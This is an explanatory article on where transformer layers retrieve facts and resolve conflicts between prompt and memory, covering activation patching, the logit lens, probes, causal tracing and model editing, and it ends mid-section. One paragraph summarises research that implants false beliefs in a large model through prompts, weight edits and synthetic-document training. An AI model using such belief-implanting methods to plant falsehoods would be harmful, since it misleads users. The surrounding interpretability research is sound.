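# Where transformer layers retrieve facts and where they overwrite them

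## What it means to retrieve or overwrite a fact at a layer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all are transformers, which convert the text to numbers, pass those numbers through a stack of layers that each alter them a little, and output a probability for every possible next word. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a reasonably good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris", although the prompt does not mention Paris. The fact comes from the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay fixed while the model runs.

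Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, have tried to find the layers at which a model retrieves a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They have also looked for where a new answer replaces the old one, for instance when the prompt states that the tower is now in Rome. One claim is that models resolve such conflicts in their middle layers. Testing this claim requires some idea of what a layer does and clear definitions of "retrieve", "overwrite" and "middle", because papers use these words differently.

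### From the prompt to the answer

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A name like "Eiffel" may take two or three. A table in the model then assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that many experiments in this field use, each vector has 1,600 entries. Each token position has its own vector, and the layers add to it in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

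Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the vector. Because the MLP has no access to other positions, information can move from one token to another only through attention heads.

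Attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model has no information about "Tower" at the first piece of "Eiffel". The last subject token, "Tower", is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. The model predicts the answer from the vector at the prompt's last token, "in".

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, recall a fact. A fact here consists of a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (located in) and an attribute (Paris). Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at the last subject token, a step called enrichment. Information about the relation reaches the last token, and later attention heads then bring the requested attribute there, a step called extraction. After the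 final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last token ("in" in this example) by an output matrix. The result is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns these logits into probabilities.

With normalisation left out, one equation covers a whole layer:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads at that position, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP. Each layer adds its attention and MLP outputs to its input. The final vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers added at that position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the model affect one another.

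### Overwriting by addition

A layer can only add to the vector it receives. To "overwrite" Paris with Rome, it must add either something that cancels the Paris content or enough Rome content to outweigh it.

Suppose that partway through the layers, the vector at "in" would give "Paris" a logit of 4 and "Rome" a logit of 1. A later head could make "Rome" the top prediction by adding 5 to its logit, which puts Rome ahead 6 to 4, or by subtracting 4 from the logit for "Paris", which puts Rome ahead 1 to 0. Someone who sees only the predicted word cannot tell these apart. In the first case, though, the Paris content is still in the vector at full strength, where later layers can use it and a researcher can find it.

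Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that later heads in a small four-layer transformer cancel an earlier head's output. One head in the first layer wrote an output that persisted through the second layer, and then six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote roughly its negative, which removed about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first head's output from the information those six heads copy, most of it stayed in the residual stream, so the six heads were responding to that output. The researchers studied one head in one small model, and the output they tracked did not encode a fact.

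Outweighing old content may be easier than cancelling it. The parts of a layer receive a copy of the residual stream normalised to a standard length, but a layer would need the original length to cancel old content exactly. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured that original length in GPT-2 XL and found that it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers it grows nearly fivefold, so content written early and then left unchanged shrinks to about a fifth of its former share of the stream. They favour the explanation that old content is hard to cancel and easy to overshadow, though they call their account of why this is useful to the model a guess.

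Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied the balance between the two in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the vector it was added to. An opposite direction suggests removal, the same direction suggests strengthening, and a right angle suggests new content. After a short early phase of strengthening, layers in the rest of the first half mostly removed existing content, then switched sharply to strengthening around the middle of the network. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same switch in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

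The measurement does not show that this is where new answers replace old ones. Csordás and colleagues mostly used ten school mathematics problems, which contained no conflicting facts. The comparison also covers the whole vector, and the difference between Paris and Rome is only a small part of it. If a layer removes one thing while adding another, the comparison shows only the removal.

### Three ways to get from Paris to Rome

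The simplest way to make a model answer "Rome" is to state that answer in the prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so they still hold whatever they held about Paris. The disagreement between the prompt and the weights, called a context-memory conflict, exists only while the model processes that prompt. Attention heads have to carry the information about Rome from the tokens where the prompt mentions it to the last token.

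A researcher can instead edit the weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues made a small, calculated change to one matrix in a single MLP of GPT-J. The model then placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and also treated it as being in Rome when asked how to get there from Berlin. Because the researchers chose which layer to edit, they knew exactly where the change was.

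The third route is to train the model further on documents in which the tower stands in Rome. Training adjusts weights wherever that improves the model's predictions, usually in many layers at once. After an edit or further training, the weights may still hold the old association as well as the new one. This is called an intra-memory conflict, and it is not visible in the prompt.

There is no strong reason to expect an edit and a prompt to override a fact at the same layer. If an edit changes what an early MLP adds at "Tower", later layers may receive only Rome, with no conflicting Paris to resolve. With a prompt, the two answers come from different sources, so either they conflict at some layer or one is blocked before reaching it.

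Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared prompting, editing and training in one model, Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false claims that ranged from plausible news to "gravity follows an inverse cube law". They prompted the model with the most effective of twenty system prompts, edited it with AlphaEdit, a recent method that changes selected MLP weights, and trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Prompted models used the false claim in practical tasks but often dropped it when told to answer from first principles, or when a second model argued against it over four turns. Edited models did poorly on nearly all the tests. Trained models mostly kept the claim under the same pressure, except where it contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

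### Erasure and suppression

Whether overwriting erases the old answer or only suppresses it matters more than whether the overwriting comes from a prompt, an edit or training. An answer is erased if nobody can recover it from the model, and suppressed if it is still recoverable but the model has stopped giving it. A prompt can only suppress an answer. Whether an edit or training erases it is an open question in each case, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) cites earlier work in which edited models went back to their previous answers under interference.

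Recovering a fact once is enough to make a case that it was suppressed, whereas failing to recover it shows only that the methods tried so far do not work. Even a successful recovery can be ambiguous, because a model that has lost the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris could still infer the answer from what it has stored about the Champ de Mars or the Paris skyline. Its answer of "Paris" under questioning would look the same as one retrieved from a suppressed link.

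Some papers, including one by Janiak and colleagues, use "erasure" to mean cancelling, which removes content from the residual stream during a single run. Cancelling doesn't change the weights, so the old fact is still intact in the next run.

### Activation patching

To find out which layers matter for an answer, researchers usually intervene on the vectors inside a running model. The standard tool is activation patching, in which one copies an internal vector from one run into the matching place in another run and sees how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the Eiffel Tower. It takes three runs:

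1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal vectors. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the MLP output of layer 10 at the last subject token, insert the vector saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the third run's output moves towards "Paris", the inserted vector carried information relevant to the answer. The usual measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no change from the Colosseum run and 1 means full recovery of the Eiffel Tower run. If the difference is 5 in the first run, −3 in the second and 1 in the third, the patch scores (1 + 3) / (5 + 3), or 0.5. Researchers then repeat the third run for every layer and position of interest.

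Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that inserting a vector from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore "Paris", while copying from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the original vector was necessary to keep it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can supply the answer alone, replacing one of them changes nothing, so a necessity test that replaces them one at a time will miss both.

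A patched vector also includes the results of all earlier computation. If inserting the output of layer 20 restores "Paris", the information was present by layer 20, but an MLP at layer 5 may have added it. And patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here call for a location, so patching will not reveal the parts of the model that handle "is in".

### Four different questions about "where"

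Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating four questions as one. The first is which weights *store* the fact. The second is at which layers the model *retrieves* the fact during a run, so that Paris becomes available. The third is which layers *resolve a conflict* by determining which of two available answers the model outputs. The fourth is the practical question of where an *edit works best*, and the answer may depend on the editing method as much as on the model.

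Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, note that "retrieval" could refer to a gradual build-up over many layers or to the point at which the vector is good enough to yield the answer. To measure the second, they froze the subject's vectors at a given layer, copied them unchanged into all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. After this layer, the subject's tokens need no further processing, but attention heads may bring the attribute to the last token much later.

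There is direct evidence that the layer where a model stores a fact can differ from the layers where an edit can change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to estimate where GPT-J stores each of 652 facts it completes correctly. They then edited the facts at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. Edits at every layer they tried except the last scored above 96%, so a successful edit is very weak evidence of where the fact was stored. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because several layers have to transform the subject's vector before the attribute is available, and an edit can succeed by interfering at any necessary step.

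Some later work still merges the two questions despite this result. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) says that standard editing methods first identify where the model stores a fact. It then defines the "decisive layer" by a different criterion, as the one where an intervention best steers the model towards the desired edit.

### Which layers are the middle ones

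Layer 16 is halfway up a 32-layer model but a third of the way up the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. To compare models, we therefore use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Some evidence supports this choice. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the layers of one Qwen model to those of a deeper, independently trained one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best.

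From here on, "middle layers" means relative depths from one third to two thirds: layers 10 to 18 in GPT-J, 16 to 32 in GPT-2 XL, and 11 to 21 in a 32-layer Llama model. The papers use the term much more loosely. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) attributes recall of the Eiffel Tower's location to "mid-layer" MLPs, citing Meng and colleagues. Their default layer for edits in GPT-J is the sixth of 28, which is earlier than the range defined here.

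| Finding | Model | Layer | Relative depth | Wording in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector sufficient for the answer, on average (Hochman and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 of 32 | 0.14 | "early-to-mid" |
| Default layer for an edit (Hase and colleagues) | GPT-J | 6 of 28 | 0.21 | "early-to-mid-layer" |
| Subject's vector sufficient for the answer, on average (Hochman and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | 8.0 of 36 | 0.22 | "early-to-mid" |
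| Strongest effect of restoring MLP outputs after adding noise to the subject (Zhang and Nanda) | GPT-2 XL | about 16 of 48 | 0.33 | "early-middle" |
| Switch from removing to strengthening (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 32B | 44 to 47 of 64 | 0.69 to 0.73 | "near the middle layers" |

Only the GPT-2 XL result reaches the middle third of the layers, at its lower edge. Some papers number the first layer 0 and others number it 1, which changes a layer's relative depth by up to 0.04 in GPT-J and by less in deeper models.

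## What reading the intermediate layers shows

The simplest way to look for retrieval and overwriting is to run a model normally, save its vectors after every layer, and work out what information they contain. Researchers do this mainly with the logit lens, which decodes a vector into words, and with probes, which are small classifiers.

### The logit lens

With the logit lens, a researcher normalises the vector $x^{\ell}$ from an earlier layer and multiplies it by the output matrix, as the model itself does after its final layer:

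$$\text{logits}^{\ell} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation. In a 32-layer model, for example, the vector at "in" might decode to word fragments after layer 8, have "Paris" among its ten highest-scoring tokens after layer 20, and have "Paris" at the top after layer 26. The method needs no training, and at the final layer it gives the model's real output.

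The logit lens also works on the output of a single attention block or MLP. A positive logit for "Paris" means that the component promotes Paris, and a negative one means that it suppresses Paris. This helps show whether a model answers "Rome" because some layer added Rome or because some layer subtracted Paris.

The logit lens can miss information in earlier layers because they may represent it differently from the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example with the 32-layer GPT-Neo 2.7B, it showed nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer, and it produced readable predictions earlier in the same example. So if "Paris" first appears at layer 20 under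 the logit lens, the model had retrieved it by then, perhaps well before.

### Probes

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on saved vectors to detect some property. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, used logistic regression, which is about the simplest kind:

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(xW)$$

The probe multiplies each entry of the vector $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability with the function $\sigma$. Suppose we want to know whether the vector at "in" contains information about whether the prompt contradicts the model's memory. We save that vector for a thousand prompts that agree with the model's memory and a thousand that disagree, train the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Training a separate probe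 for each layer shows at which layer the information becomes readable.

Unlike the logit lens, a probe can find information that does not correspond to any output word, such as whether two sources disagree. It can also learn shortcuts. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks to name the colour of an object from the vectors of six models. The right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but control probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that a probe can score well while ignoring its input.

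### Conflicts between the prompt and memory

Probes trained by Zhao and colleagues provide the main observational support for the middle-layer claim. They used Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and NQSwap, a dataset of questions with passages in which another name replaces the correct answer. They first asked the model each question without a passage to see what it answered from memory. They then gave it a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer, and trained probes on the vector at the last token, just before the model begins its answer, to tell the two cases apart. No question appeared in both the training and test data.

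Probes on the early layers did no better than chance. Accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% around layers 13 and 14 (a relative depth of 0.41 to 0.44), and then fell slightly. After layer 14, probes on the separate attention and MLP outputs did clearly worse than probes on the whole residual stream, which suggests that later layers add little new information about the conflict. Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 layers, showed the same trend on NQSwap and on two other datasets, Macnoise and ConflictQA.

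The researchers then trained probes on only the contradicting passages to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. The probes' accuracy rose gradually across the layers and peaked at layers 16 to 17, a relative depth of 0.50 to 0.53. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model selects a source after it detects the conflict.

From about layer 20 to layer 30, a small number of entries in the residual stream also hold more of the vector's total size when the model follows the passage, a property the researchers call skewness. The vector's length does not differ significantly. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for runs with correct and incorrect answers, whose vectors differ much more in direction than in length. The difference in skewness appears mostly after the middle third of the network, at relative depths of 0.63 to 0.94,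 and it may be a consequence of the model's choice rather than part of how it chooses.

The same group repeated the conflict probes in a larger project on controlling which source a model uses, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024). Probe performance rose towards the middle layers and then declined in both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Editing the vectors of one layer at a time to favour one source also worked best in what they call the mid-layers. The term is again rather loose, since their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, edit layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31, and the second group lies beyond two thirds of the depth. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes a separate probing study from 2024 that also points to the middle layers, particularly at the tokens that express the relation.

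The results agree across models and datasets, which is good evidence that probes can read something about the conflict from the middle layers, but it is less clear what they are reading. Replacing a name can make a passage read oddly, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) notes that incoherent substitutions signal implausibility. A probe could therefore detect a strange passage even if the model never compared it with memory. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the trend also appears on ConflictQA, where the contradicting passages are fluent.

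A more serious problem is that the conflict probe may partly detect which answer the model will give. A passage that supports the model's memory leads to the remembered answer, whereas a contradicting passage often leads to a different one. In the steering experiments, the researchers edited layer 15 to push the model towards its memory, and the conflict probe immediately performed worse, although the prompts still contradicted what the model remembered. Pushing the model towards the passage made the probe perform better. If the probe detected only disagreement, its performance should not depend much on which source the model favours. If its signal already contains some of the outcome, the case that the model detects the conflict first and decides later is weaker.

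The probe that predicts the winning source has a similar problem. A famous fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, may well be harder to override than the location of an obscure bridge. The probe could then predict the winner from how well the model has learned the subject, before the model has compared the two answers. A gap of two or three layers between the peaks of two classifiers trained on different examples is also weak evidence for the order of events.

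### Late suppression of answers already given

Observations of models answering questions with several correct answers point to much later layers. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, which each have 32 layers, to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. After listing Beijing and Shanghai, for example, a model has to recall another Chinese city without repeating either. Yan and Jia kept only the cases where all three answers were correct, between 116 and 1,285 for each model and dataset, and applied the logit lens to the output of every attention block and MLP at the last token.

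In the middle layers, attention mainly copied information about the subject to the last token. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including those the model had already given. Around layer 28, a relative depth of 0.88, both attention and the MLPs began to lower the logits of the earlier answers. Comparing MLP outputs with and without attention from the last token to the earlier answers showed that the MLPs normally use information from those answers to strengthen this suppression and to promote new answers.

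This is fairly close to retrieving Paris and then suppressing it. The model promotes Beijing again along with the other cities, then suppresses it near the end. If models treated a contradicted memory the same way, they would finish resolving a conflict between Paris and Rome well after the middle layers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports another late effect in a GPT-2 XL model with conflicting facts in its weights. The model's logit-lens uncertainty starts to differ from that of a conflict-free model only at layer 40 of 48.

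However, the mechanism that keeps the model from repeating Beijing, a correct answer, may have no role when a prompt contradicts Paris by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Yan and Jia warn that the logit lens is less reliable in early layers, and that it is hard to tell whether an MLP retrieves an answer from its weights or only amplifies one already in the residual stream. The late suppression is a stronger result than the apparent start of retrieval, since the logit lens is most reliable near the output.

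### Layers that reverse the previous layer

Probes and the logit lens don't directly show whether one layer removes what another has written. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues looked for such removal in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Like Csordás and colleagues, they compared directions, but between the outputs of different layers. Their measure, cosine similarity, runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. They averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

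In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed the same way. The negative similarity was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B, a model with public training checkpoints, and began to appear about a fifth of the way through.

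Patrawala and colleagues also tested whether a layer responds to the one before it. When they doubled a layer's contribution to the residual stream, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing contribution. They then calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in its input. A response of −1 in a given direction means the layer cancels the change completely, 0 means it leaves the change alone, and a positive number means it strengthens the change. For the fifty directions that make up the largest part of the previous layer's output, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancels some parts of that output almost exactly and reinforces others.

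This is literal overwriting in the residual stream, but only of part of what each layer writes. If two neighbouring outputs have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first added. The fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the variation in the first layer's output.

The experiments used ordinary text and did not examine conflicts between facts, so the reversal is also not evidence that models overwrite facts this way. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that one layer outputs several interpretations and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might output hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only millions. Since the reversal mostly affects the output of the layer immediately before, it could not easily remove Paris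 content that had built up over ten layers. The heads that Janiak and colleagues studied did remove an output from two layers earlier, but in a much smaller model.

GPT-2 is one of the two model families without the effect. Much of the evidence on factual recall comes from GPT-2 XL, so using this mechanism to explain those results would be a mistake.

### Readable information and used information

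If a probe can read information from a layer, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established. Suppose a model always gives "Paris" a logit of 0. It gives "Rome" a logit of −2 normally and −1 when the prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model answers "Paris" every time, yet anyone who sees the logit for "Rome" can tell whether the prompt placed the tower there. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses an example with the same structure to show that a wrong answer does not imply lost information.

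*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in real models. On a task with competing variables, a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model chose wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. A model could therefore have resolved the conflict in favor of "Rome" even if a probe still finds Paris in its last layers.

Information can also affect a model's answer when probes can't easily read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probes with activation patching in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those vectors, but patching them no longer changed the answer. If language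 models behave similarly under conflict, the layer where a probe is most accurate could easily differ from the layer where the information most affects the answer.

Nadaf found that the logit lens missed information in a task on capital cities with Llama 3.1 8B. At its best layer, the lens put the right capital among the top ten tokens for 5.6% of the prompts. A small neural network trained on the same vectors reached 39.6% at layer 2, its best layer, which was 27 percentage points above its shuffled-label control. Some information about the capital was apparently present by layer 2 in a form that the lens could not decode.

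Nadaf also derived a vector from example questions and answers and added it at layer 4, after which the model gave the right capital 88% of the time. This score is not directly comparable with the 5.6% he contrasts it with, because the lens was scored on the first token of the answer, in runs without the added vector, whereas the steered model could give the answer anywhere in five tokens. The 5.6% also came from the last layer, where the lens reads the model's own output, so a decoding failure cannot explain it.

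To find out whether a readable signal affects the answer, researchers have to change it. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the average last-token vector for questions alone with the average for the same questions after a contradicting passage. They added the difference to the model's vectors at a layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. With this change, 56.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on NQSwap came from memory, up from 33.7%. Differences based on agreeing or irrelevant passages worked less well, so the presence of a passage doesn't fully explain the effect. The difference can therefore influence whether the model answers from memory or from the passage. But a change at one layer also alters the input to every later layer, so the model could still make the choice in any of them.

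## Intervening on activations during ordinary recall

In this section's experiments, the model recalls "Paris" with no conflicting answer, and researchers damage, block or replace parts of its computation to find out which layers recall depends on. Knowing which layers normally retrieve "Paris" helps researchers tell whether a new answer blocks that retrieval or competes with its result.

The standard account of recall comes from two methods, causal tracing (2022) and attention knockout (2023). Both were developed mainly on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards, and later work has revised several parts of the account.

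### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing to find the internal vectors that carry a fact. It is a form of activation patching, but it uses random noise where the earlier example used a second landmark. Applied to the Eiffel Tower, it has three steps:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" normally. The researcher saves all the internal vectors and the probability of "Paris".
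2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, so the model loses most of the information about which subject it is dealing with, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one clean vector, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there without further interference.

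Two differences in probability summarise the result:

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o] \qquad\qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Here $o$ is the correct answer, $P$ is its probability in the clean run, and $P_*$ is its probability in the corrupted run. The last run restores the vector $h_i^{\ell}$ at token $i$ and layer $\ell$. The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the answer's probability, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring this one vector raises it again. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.30 in the clean run, 0.05 with noise and 0.15 after the restoration, the total effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.10.

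Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect in GPT-2 XL was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss, even though the subject's initial vectors were still noisy. At the same token, restoring only the MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Restoring vectors at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects in the late layers, as expected, because the model predicts the answer from that position. Attention mattered more there.

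Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the MLPs. A clean vector restored at a low layer can affect the answer directly or through the MLPs above it, so they froze those MLPs at their outputs from the corrupted run. Vectors restored at the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those restored at higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs made no such difference. The low-layer vectors apparently identify the subject, but the MLPs still have to turn that into information the model can use.

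From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLPs over a range of middle layers each add remembered properties of the subject, and that attention in high layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any MLP in that range could store any fact equally well. Their peak, at layer 15 of 48, has a relative depth of 0.31, just below the middle third.

### Attention knockout and the three steps of recall

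Causal tracing shows where useful information is present, but it doesn't show when that information moves from the subject to the last token. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking the movement. An attention head first calculates a score for each earlier position and then converts the scores into weights. Adding minus infinity to a score makes the weight exactly zero:

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,\,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

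The model adds the matrix $M$ to the scores. Position $r$ receives information and position $c$ supplies it. With $r$ at "in" and $c$ at "Tower", no head in that layer can carry anything from "Tower" to "in". Information could still get through in a neighbouring layer, so the researchers blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly.

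Blocking attention from the last token to the subject's tokens reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the relation first, and then about the subject.

For the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last subject token and took the fifty highest-scoring tokens. They counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the tokens decoded at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Stark" and "armor". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same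 to attention cut it by less than 30%.

To measure extraction, the researchers decoded what each attention block added at the last token and checked whether the top decoded token was the model's final answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30.2%. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention heads subject vectors from early layers, extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

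The heads do more than copy an answer that is already prominent. Just before an extraction, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens decoded from the subject's vector. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, the weights of some head alone linked the subject to the attribute. In GPT-2 XL, these heads were mostly in layers 24 to 45, at relative depths of 0.50 to 0.94. Some of what a model has learned about the Eiffel Tower may therefore be in fairly late attention heads.

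Blocking connections gives better evidence for the order of the steps than the logit lens gives for what each step contains, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. The account also describes only the typical case, since for nearly a third of the facts, no attention block had the answer as its top token.

### Minimal paths through the layers

Neither method shows whether the model needs every layer between the subject's initial vector and the enriched one. Hochman and colleagues examined this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts per model, all with one-token answers that the model predicted correctly.

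They used two operations, called lock and isolate. Lock freezes the subject's vectors, as described earlier, to find the layer after which the subject's tokens need no more processing. Isolate tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It keeps a chosen set of layers and gives each of them the output of the previous one in the set. The layers in between receive vectors from a run with a different subject of the same type and with the same number of tokens.

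One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with Bill Gates as the other subject. Suppose that lock shows that layer 9 is sufficient. The search then tries sending Merkel's initial vectors straight to a later layer, while the skipped layers process Gates. If the vectors jump to layer 5, the model answers "English", so the jump has skipped something necessary. If they jump to layer 4, the model still answers "German". The search keeps layer 4 and finds the longest jump from there that still gives "German", which leads to layer 8. The result is a minimal path, in which every layer is necessary.

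Processing of the subject finished early on average, at layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, but for some facts it continued to layer 15 or even 20. Nearly all paths contained several layers, so the model usually did not retrieve a fact at a single layer. In Llama, 33.1% of paths skipped at least one unnecessary layer, and the average number skipped was 0.7. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths did, and the average was 2.0. The paper's title calls retrieval "non-contiguous", which describes Qwen much better than Llama.

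When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue past the usual end point, they found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer, ending on average at layer 13.9 in Llama (relative depth 0.44) and layer 18.1 in Qwen (0.50). Both models can therefore complete a fact in their middle layers, although they normally finish processing the subject well before that. For about a third of the facts, the researchers could also join the beginning of one path to the end of another and still get the right answer.

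Even if the subject's tokens need no further processing after layer 4 or 5, the vector there often doesn't contain everything the model uses. Lock leaves everything below the chosen layer intact, including whatever the subject's tokens have already sent to later tokens. When the researchers kept only the vector from the chosen layer and replaced the earlier ones with those of another subject, Llama failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%.

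The search for alternative paths is greedy, always taking the longest jump that works, so it can miss valid paths, and the researchers regard their figures as a lower bound on redundancy. They also don't know whether a model ever uses the deeper paths in a normal run. These paths could be leftovers from training that become active only under intervention.

The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. In a second version of the search, the skipped layers received a repeated vector of the right subject instead of vectors from a different subject. The usual paths barely changed, but the alternative ones now ended at layer 17.7 in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that vectors from another subject force the model to compute the attribute earlier in order to override the conflicting signal. If this hypothesis is right, a conflicting signal could change the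 depth of retrieval itself.

### Differences between model families

In the standard account, early MLPs are mainly responsible for enrichment. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the older experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 correctly completed facts per model. They focused on the last subject token.

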